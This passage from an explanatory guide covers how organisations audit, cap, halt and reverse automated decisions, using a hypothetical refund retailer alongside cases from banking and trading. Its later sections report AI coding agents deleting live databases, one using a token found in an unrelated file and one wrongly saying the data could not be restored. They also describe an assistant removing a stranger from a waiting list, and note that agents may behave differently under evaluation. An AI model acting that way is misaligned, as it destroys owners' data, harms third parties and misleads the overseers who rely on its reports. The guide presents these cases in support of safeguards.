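| 300 | 47% | Up to about 1%, or 187 a day | 45 hours |
| 1,400 | 95% | Up to about 0.2%, or 40 a day | 210 hours |

For the second column, the chance that one randomly chosen claim is proper is 1 − 40/18,660, or 0.99786. The chance that 300 in a row are proper is that number to the power of 300, or about 0.53, which leaves a 47% chance of finding at least one improper claim. The third column uses the rule of thumb that if *n* random checks find nothing, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level.

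Checking 300 claims would take half the checkers' day, and finding no fraud would prove little. A manager could truthfully report "no fraud found in 300 claims" while the retailer was still paying 187 improper claims a day.

The same sample is much more likely to reveal a broken setting. With the threshold entered as 2.0, a sample of 300 would contain about six improper claims, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.2%.

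An audit is fair to customers as long as checkers can work from order and courier records. It becomes unfair if honest customers have to prove, weeks later, that a parcel never came, or if a benefits office stops someone's payment because their name was drawn. The selection also has to be random in practice. If auditors look mostly at customers from one district, they will find more improper claims there than elsewhere, and may then keep looking there for that reason.

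### Deciding a few cases differently

An audit of paid claims doesn't cover the claims the software refuses. Suppose it refuses 100 claims a day because their scores are above 0.7. The retailer could pick five of these at random each day, give them to a checker and pay any that turn out to be proper. If 20 of the 100 claims checked over twenty days were proper, the software probably refused about 400 proper claims out of 2,000, and the true number is likely between roughly 250 and 580. The checks would cost £300.

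Sometimes an investigation cannot reveal the truth. A lender finds out whether an applicant would have repaid only by granting the loan, so to check its refusals it would have to lend to a few randomly chosen people below its cut-off and accept some losses. It could instead use statistics to correct for the missing outcomes, but *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, by De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, warns that standard corrections often fail, even when the data include everything that influenced the original decisions. For example, such corrections usually give more weight to cases with known outcomes that resemble the missing ones, and a lender that has refused every applicant of a certain kind has no such cases.

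Whether a random exception is fair depends mainly on whether it helps or hurts the person affected. Someone who gets an extra chance of a refund has little to complain about. Refusing a few valid claims to see what happens would be indefensible, and stopping a few people's benefits would be far worse. Generous exceptions can also do harm. A borrower may end up with a debt they can't repay, or a released defendant may hurt someone. Public bodies may have no legal power to treat similar cases differently on purpose, so they would usually do better to review a random share of refusals than to reverse refusals at random.

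### Planting test cases

A planted case is an invented case whose right answer the organisation already knows. Airports use them to test screeners, and they work equally well on software. The retailer could send itself ten false claims a day, chosen so that a working detector would have a 90% chance of catching each one. If all ten got through, the detector would almost certainly be broken.

Starling could have found the fault in its sanctions screening by planting one fictitious customer. The screening left out 3,049 of the 3,088 people on the sanctions list, so a customer with the details of a randomly chosen listed person would have had about a 99% chance of exposing the error. The result might have taken two weeks, because Starling screened its customers only once every fourteen days. TD Bank could have found which payment types its system ignored by sending one rule-breaking test payment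 of each type.

Planted claims take little effort, but they test only for problems that someone has thought of, so a detector could catch every one and still miss a new kind of fraud. The retailer must also remove the planted claims from its statistics afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that AI agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so an agent that recognises a planted claim may treat it more carefully than a real one. Taking the details from old claims and changing the names would make planted claims harder to recognise.

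Planted cases rarely affect customers, but if the retailer used a real person's name and address, that person might end up on a fraud database. Planted cases also take up reviewers' time, which matters at a benefits office where people are waiting for money. Staff who are punished for missing them will learn to spot tests instead of fraud.

### Reconciling two records

Reconciliation means comparing a system's records with an independent record of the same events. The retailer can match each refund on its payment provider's statement with an approved claim in its own database. This would reveal duplicate refunds, payments that nobody logged, and the forgotten lost-parcel script, but not a false claim that looks correct in both records.

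Comparing totals can be enough to detect this kind of harm. A monthly comparison at TD Bank would have shown that the transactions it processed were worth about twelve times as much as those its rules had examined. Commonwealth Bank could have found its missing cash reports by comparing the reports it filed with the deposits its machines had counted. Both comparisons would have needed the full list of transactions, because a report drawn from the monitoring system would have left out the ones that system had missed.

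Comparing account activity with reported sales might also have exposed a TD Bank customer listed as a heating and air-conditioning company. According to FinCEN, the company had reported annual sales of no more than $500,000, but suspicious transactions in its accounts came to over $3.5 million in nine months and showed signs of human trafficking. TD identified the activity only after law enforcement contacted the bank.

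Once built, software can do most of the matching, so staff mainly spend their time investigating the differences. Many will have innocent causes, such as a refund made just before midnight that the two systems record under different dates. Reconciliation becomes unfair when an organisation treats a difference as proof of wrongdoing. Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS both found real differences between records that measured different things, and people then had to prove their innocence.

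### Counting reversed decisions

Appeals let the retailer check refusals with little extra work, because the customer supplies the facts and someone has to look at the case again anyway. The retailer needs to record which rule led to each refusal and calculate the share of appeals that succeed under each rule. If customers win 20% of appeals overall but 80% of those about the fourteen-day limit, the retailer should examine that limit.

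The reversal rate does not measure how many refusals are wrong. Suppose the software closes 1,000 claims in a month, 40 customers object and 30 of them win. The other 960 closures could all be right or all be wrong, so the share of wrong closures could be anywhere from 3% to 99%. This is the selective labels problem again, because customers decide which cases are reviewed. In Michigan, the state eventually reversed about 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The retailer can narrow the range by checking a random sample of the 960.

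Appeals also rely on people the system has already harmed to detect the problem, and this is more unfair if the retailer pays the thirty who win but leaves the other refusals in place. When several appeals succeed for the same reason, the retailer should look for every other claim refused under the same rule.

### Charting slow drift

A detector can also get worse so gradually that no single day looks odd. A cumulative-sum chart detects this by adding up small differences from an expected figure. Suppose the retailer normally flags 1,340 claims a day, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 60. Each day it subtracts that day's count from 1,340, subtracts another 30 to allow for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero if the total becomes negative. It investigates if the total passes 300.

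| Day | Claims flagged | Shortfall | Shortfall minus 30 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,290 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 1,330 | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,260 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 1,280 | 60 | 30 | 80 |
| 5 | 1,300 | 40 | 10 | 90 |

If the average has fallen permanently by 60, the total rises by about 30 a day and passes 300 after about ten days. A simpler alarm, triggered only when a single day falls below 1,160, three standard deviations below the original average, would take about 44 days. Each would give a false alarm less than once in two years if the daily numbers follow a bell curve and one day does not affect the next. Real claims rise and fall with weekdays and holidays, so the retailer would have to adjust for those first.

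Slow growth can be just as hard to notice. FinCEN reports that TD customers' cash withdrawals in Colombia, where the bank has no branches, grew by roughly 50% a year for four years. If the growth was steady, it was only about 3.4% a month, but it would have multiplied the total by five over the four years. TD's investigators noticed suspicious accounts of this kind in 2019, but the bank took two years to introduce a manual check for them.

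A chart costs very little to run, but it can only reveal a change from the expected figure. If the retailer took that figure from a period when the detector was already faulty, the chart would stay flat. The expected figure should come from an audit or from a calculation of what a working system would flag. Starling had no expected figure, although even a rough guess would have shown that zero was wrong.

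A total can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose wrongful flags double for customers who file 2% of the retailer's claims, perhaps because a courier records rural addresses badly. Total flags would rise by about 20 a day, which is less than the allowance, so a chart of increases would probably never signal the change. Separate charts for each group would help, but with twenty charts the retailer could expect a false alarm about every six or seven weeks. If an alarm automatically tightened the threshold, a storm that delayed thousands of parcels would also cause honest customers' refunds to be stopped.

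### Dividing the checkers' day

The retailer's twelve checkers can review 600 claims a day, and every audit takes time from reviewing flagged claims. Suppose the retailer sets aside 100 of those checks for audits: 60 for a random sample of claims the software has paid, 28 for claims it has refused or closed, and 12 for planted claims. The checkers then review 500 flagged claims, starting with those with the largest expected loss. About one in eight of the flagged claims they already leave unchecked is improper. If that also holds for the 100 they give up, the retailer pays about 12 more improper claims a day, costing it nearly £500 a day, or roughly £180,000 a year.

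The retailer could discover a threshold mistakenly set to 2.0 at almost no cost by counting flagged claims. The audits are more useful for finding errors that don't change the number of flags. Suppose a new kind of fraud adds 180 improper claims a day and the detector misses them all. The number of flags stays the same while the retailer loses an extra £7,200 a day. At 60 checks a day, the random sample would find three or four improper claims in five days, where it would normally find one at most. The 100 checks would pay for themselves if they revealed one such fraud a year about 25 days sooner than the retailer would otherwise notice it.

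## Limiting, stopping and reversing losses

An audit can take days to find a fault, and the retailer keeps paying in the meantime. It can estimate the cost in advance:

loss = actions per hour × loss per action × (hours to detect + hours to stop)

Suppose a fault makes the refund software pay false claims at its ordinary rate of 833 an hour, at £40 each. Staff take six hours to notice and another half hour to reach someone who can switch the software off. The retailer loses 833 × £40 × 6.5, or about £217,000. At the worst rate in its register, £18 million an hour, it would lose £117 million.

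The formula also gives the maximum cap. A cap is a hard limit on the number, value or speed of actions. Something outside the deciding system has to enforce it, because a fault in the refund software could also disable a limit inside that software. If the directors will accept a loss of £100,000 and a fault lasts six and a half hours, the software may pay no more than £100,000 / 6.5, or about £15,400 an hour. It pays more than £33,000 in an average hour, so this cap would block honest refunds all day. The directors can accept a larger loss or find faults faster. If staff could notice and stop a fault within an hour, the cap could be £100,000 an hour, about three times the normal amount.

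They need to settle this before launch. Once a fault has started, staff can shorten only the time it lasts.

### What each control would stop

Suppose the retailer caps refunds at £880,000 a day, 10% above the usual £800,000. Someone then sets the software to send amounts in pence to a field that expects pounds, so it pays 100 times what each customer is owed. The average claim of £40 becomes a payment of £4,000, which is still below the payment account's limit of £5,000. If every claim is for £40, the software reaches the cap after 220 claims, in about a quarter of an hour. The retailer owed those customers £8,800, so it has overpaid them by £871,200.

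A second fault pays 5% of claims twice. This costs £40,000 a day and brings the daily total to £840,000, so the total never reaches the cap. After 22 days, this fault has cost more than the first. A day with 10% more legitimate claims than usual would reach the cap without any fault.

| Control | Every claim paid a hundredfold | 5% of claims paid twice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most £200 a refund | Blocks all but the smallest claims | No effect | Staff must pay larger refunds |
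| At most £400 a customer each month | Blocks most claims | Almost no effect | Frequent shoppers have to wait for a checker |
| At most £880,000 a day | Stops after 220 claims | No effect | Blocks honest refunds on busy days |
| One refund an order, no higher than its price | Blocks nearly all | Blocks all | Customers who return items separately need a checker |
| Automatic halt when the last 100 refunds average over £80 | Halts after two claims | No effect | A run of expensive honest claims can halt refunds |
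| Money leaves after 24 hours | No loss if staff notice and stop it within a day | The same | Every honest customer waits a day longer |
| Manual stop | Depends on when someone notices | The same | Someone must always be on duty |

The check against the order is the only cap in the table that deals with both faults, because it compares each refund with what the customer paid. The others check only amounts, and £40 is a normal amount even when the refund is a duplicate. A cap per customer is more useful against a thief who sends many refunds to one card.

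A delay gives staff time to cancel payments that the software has already approved. In the formula, the hours of delay are subtracted from the hours taken to detect and stop the fault. With a four-hour delay, the six-and-a-half-hour fault costs the retailer two and a half hours of refunds, or about £83,000. The retailer could spare most customers the wait by delaying only unusually large refunds.

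A manual stop can deal with any fault a person recognises, including one that no automatic halt is set to detect, but people are slow. The stop should also work without relying on the refund software, for example by cancelling the software's key at the payment provider. The retailer can measure the "hours to stop" by holding a drill at two in the morning, when the only person with the password may be asleep.

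### The American rule on market access

US law requires stockbrokers to set such limits. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also be designed to reject orders that look like mistakes, because their price or size is out of range or because they seem to duplicate other orders. The broker may check size on each order separately or over a short period.

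The broker must keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer whose program sends the orders cannot also control the limits on those orders. Surveillance staff must immediately receive reports of completed trades. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The rule gives no amounts. Brokers differ too much for one figure to suit them all, but without one a broker could set a limit so high that it never stops anything. Knight Capital was subject to the rule when Power Peg ran for 45 minutes, so the rule does not guarantee working caps. The retailer could still copy the rule's structure by placing a limit on total refunds, a limit on each refund and a check for duplicates outside the refund software.

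### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup's London trading arm had several limits in place when it made a mistaken order, and UK regulators described what each one did in their notices. On May 2, 2022, a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million in the quantity field instead of the value field. The FCA says this created an order to sell 58 million units of a share index, a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader checked the total, but the outside price feed used to calculate it was down. The system instead multiplied the quantity by a default price of −1 and showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

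The order system had hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and soft ones, which a trader could dismiss. The basket set off 711 warnings, 65 of them hard blocks, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm. A single window listed them all but displayed only the first 18 lines. The trader could click "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose the second without scrolling down.

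| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading algorithm did not accept some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| The algorithm suspended others after they had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest could still run until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

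The hard blocks applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. The $100 million limit on the whole basket was soft. Because of the missing price data, it produced only a warning that the system could not find the total. A final window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on whole baskets since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the trade. The FCA says that such a block in London would have cancelled the entire basket. The $4 billion limit was 69 times what the trader meant to sell, which suggests that a cap can catch typing errors without ever interfering with intended trades. Limits on single items cannot replace a limit on the total. Citigroup later cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million, but 291 orders just under that limit would still come to nearly $73 billion.

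Citigroup had also loosened an automatic halt and never reviewed it. The algorithm suspended trading in a stock if the price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when COVID had unsettled markets, staff raised the limit from 5% to 15%, and it was still 15% two years later. The halt suspended only eight orders in the mistaken basket, though other automatic controls suspended many more.

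People reacted even more slowly. The trader noticed a strange figure in a risk report at 9:07, about ten minutes after selling began, and then needed several attempts and more than three minutes to cancel. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent its email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

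By the time the selling stopped, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, at about $100 million a minute, and a broad index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million. A quarter of the selling time came after the trader had noticed something was wrong, so a stop button that worked the first time would have shortened the selling. The total could have been far larger if the trader had not chosen an algorithm that spreads its sales over the day, which, like a delay before payment, left time to intervene.

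The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The PRA said that it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls, and that the firm tested its systems one at a time, never following an order through all of them. Citigroup added the $4 billion block in London within two weeks of the trade.

### Deleted databases and a lost place in a queue

Caps work well for payments, where a small loss is tolerable. They help less when a single action can cause a huge loss, as two companies found when AI agents deleted their live databases.

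In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. SaaStr says that he had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. But the test and live versions of his app shared one database, so the agent could change live data regardless of its instructions.

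Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable" and began separating the two databases that weekend (The Stack, 2025). According to Replit's documentation, agent sessions now connect to the development database, while the published app uses a different one.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its database on April 24, 2026. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem while working in a test environment. The agent found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also carried permission to delete volumes.

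The backups appeared to have been deleted with the volume, and the newest other copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data by the following Monday, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

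PocketOS and Railway disagree about whether the token's permissions could have been narrower. Crane writes that every Railway token gives full control. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. PocketOS's token could delete its database, and neither Cursor's built-in rules nor PocketOS's own instructions stopped the agent from using the token.

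Crane also quotes a long "confession" in which the agent lists the rules it broke. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model asked for an explanation will write a plausible one whether or not it matches what happened. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether a backup existed, which is much easier to check. Investigators should rely on the commands in the log.

An agent can also harm someone who never used it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed. Without its user's explicit approval, the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. The gym could perhaps have put the customer back on the list, but only before the class took place. ASD recommends that a person approve an agent's actions, particularly when they involve other people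 or outside services. The gym also needed to check that whoever cancels a place has the right to do so, because it cannot rely on every visitor's assistant to get approval first.

### Backups, soft deletion and separate credentials

Soft deletion hides data for a while before erasing it. Railway already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but carried out the same command immediately when a program sent it. In *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), Railway announced that deletions sent by programs can now be undone for 48 hours too. This would have let PocketOS restore everything in moments. But a 48-hour window that opens on a Friday afternoon closes on Sunday afternoon, before many offices reopen.

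Soft deletion also protects only against the commands it covers. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a post on Railway's user forum, docrocket-mad describes erasing data inside a database while leaving the volume in place, so there was no deleted volume to restore. According to another post, Railway could do nothing without a backup. Nobody has verified the case, but soft deletion of volumes does not cover data erased inside a database.

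A backup covers more kinds of damage, but restoring it loses any changes made since the backup. It must be stored where the deleting account cannot reach it and kept for longer than a fault takes to detect. Replit's *Data recovery* says its Core plan keeps seven days of history for a live database, so that history cannot undo an error that nobody notices for eight days. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. Its documentation recommends that customers also make and control their own copies, which they can test cheaply.

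Separate credentials are the only one of the three remedies that prevents the deletion. If the agent's token works only on test data, any damage is limited to that data. This fails when a more powerful token is in a file the agent can read, as at PocketOS. A company should therefore begin with separate credentials and keep backups in case they fail. Soft deletion costs little and makes the most common accidents easy to fix, but it would be a poor choice as the only protection.

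The retailer can apply the same ideas to its other decisions by storing closed claims so that staff can reopen them, and by holding unusual refunds for a day before paying them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

### What to do after stopping the system

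After a stop, the retailer's first job is to copy the records before anyone repairs anything: the logs, the configuration, the claims as they stood and the payment provider's statement. For an AI agent, it also needs a record of every tool call. Staff under pressure tend to change things, as Knight's did when they removed the working code, and may erase the evidence of what went wrong.

It should then check what effects the stop has had. If the retailer halts all refunds to end the double payments, it saves £40,000 a day but keeps about 19,600 honest customers waiting. Passing the claims to the twelve checkers would not help much, because they would need 33 days to check one day's claims. It would be better to stop refunds only on orders that have already been refunded. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, but they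 also recommend designs that keep part of a service running when something fails. For a benefits office, the safe state is usually to stop suspensions and keep paying people.

Restarting the software can create new errors. If it sent a refund just before the halt but did not record it, the claim will look unpaid and the software will pay it again. The retailer can prevent this by giving each refund a unique reference that the payment provider will accept only once.

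Next, the retailer has to find every affected case by rerunning all claims made since the fault began, using the corrected configuration. The start date should come from the configuration history, not from the first complaint. Rerunning claims can miss cases where a correct decision was carried out wrongly, such as a double payment, so the retailer also needs to reconcile payments against decisions. If an AI agent decides the claims, a person should review any refusal that repeated runs do not clearly confirm.

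The retailer should then correct the cases without waiting for complaints. Suppose a fault closed 3,000 valid claims of £40 each and 4% of the customers object. If the retailer pays only those who object, it pays £4,800 and keeps £115,200 that belongs to the other 2,880. It already has their names and card details, so it can pay them and explain why. Delay makes this harder, as with the Robodebt claimants who will wait until at least mid-2028 for individual payments. Michigan's review of its fraud findings also came too late to undo much of the harm the accusations had caused.

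Recovering overpayments needs more care. After thirty days, the double-payment fault has sent 30,000 customers an extra £40 each, £1.2 million in all. Automatically taking the money back from their cards would be another mass decision based on records that have just proved unreliable. The retailer made the mistake, so it should show each customer both payments and give them time to reply. It may decide that some sums aren't worth pursuing.

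### Who answers for the result

A company may have no right to reverse its software's decisions. *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal, concerned trades on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. In 2017, a fault on the exchange led B2C2's trading program to sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its own terms said that completed orders were irreversible.

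The court held that Quoine had broken its contract. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. Because both sides had traded by computer, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program. He had set the high price as a precaution, without expecting to exploit anyone's mistake. One judge disagreed and thought it was enough that any reasonable trader who saw the price would have recognised a serious error. The majority's approach favours companies that plan ahead, so if the retailer wants to be able to cancel duplicate or obviously wrong refunds, its terms should give it that right in advance.

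In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a passenger whose grandmother had died that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, which was contrary to the airline's policy. Air Canada refused his claim and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and ordered it to pay about C$800. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but few courts seem likely to accept the airline's argument.

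Neither ruling settles what happens when an AI agent takes a step that nobody programmed or foresaw. The Singapore test works for a program that always does the same thing with the same input, because the programmer's intentions are reasonably good evidence of the program's purpose. But the developer of a general coding agent has no particular intentions about PocketOS's database. The reasoning in *Moffatt* applies more easily to AI agents, and would make PocketOS responsible first to the rental companies that paid for its service. How much PocketOS could then recover from Cursor or Railway would depend largely on its contracts with them.

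The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to name in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. The retailer could do this by naming, in each entry of its decision register, the person who may stop the system at any hour and the person who must approve the corrections afterwards. The person approving corrections should have a separate budget for them, because a manager who has to take £120,000 for wrongly refused customers from the refund team's own money has a reason to wait for complaints.
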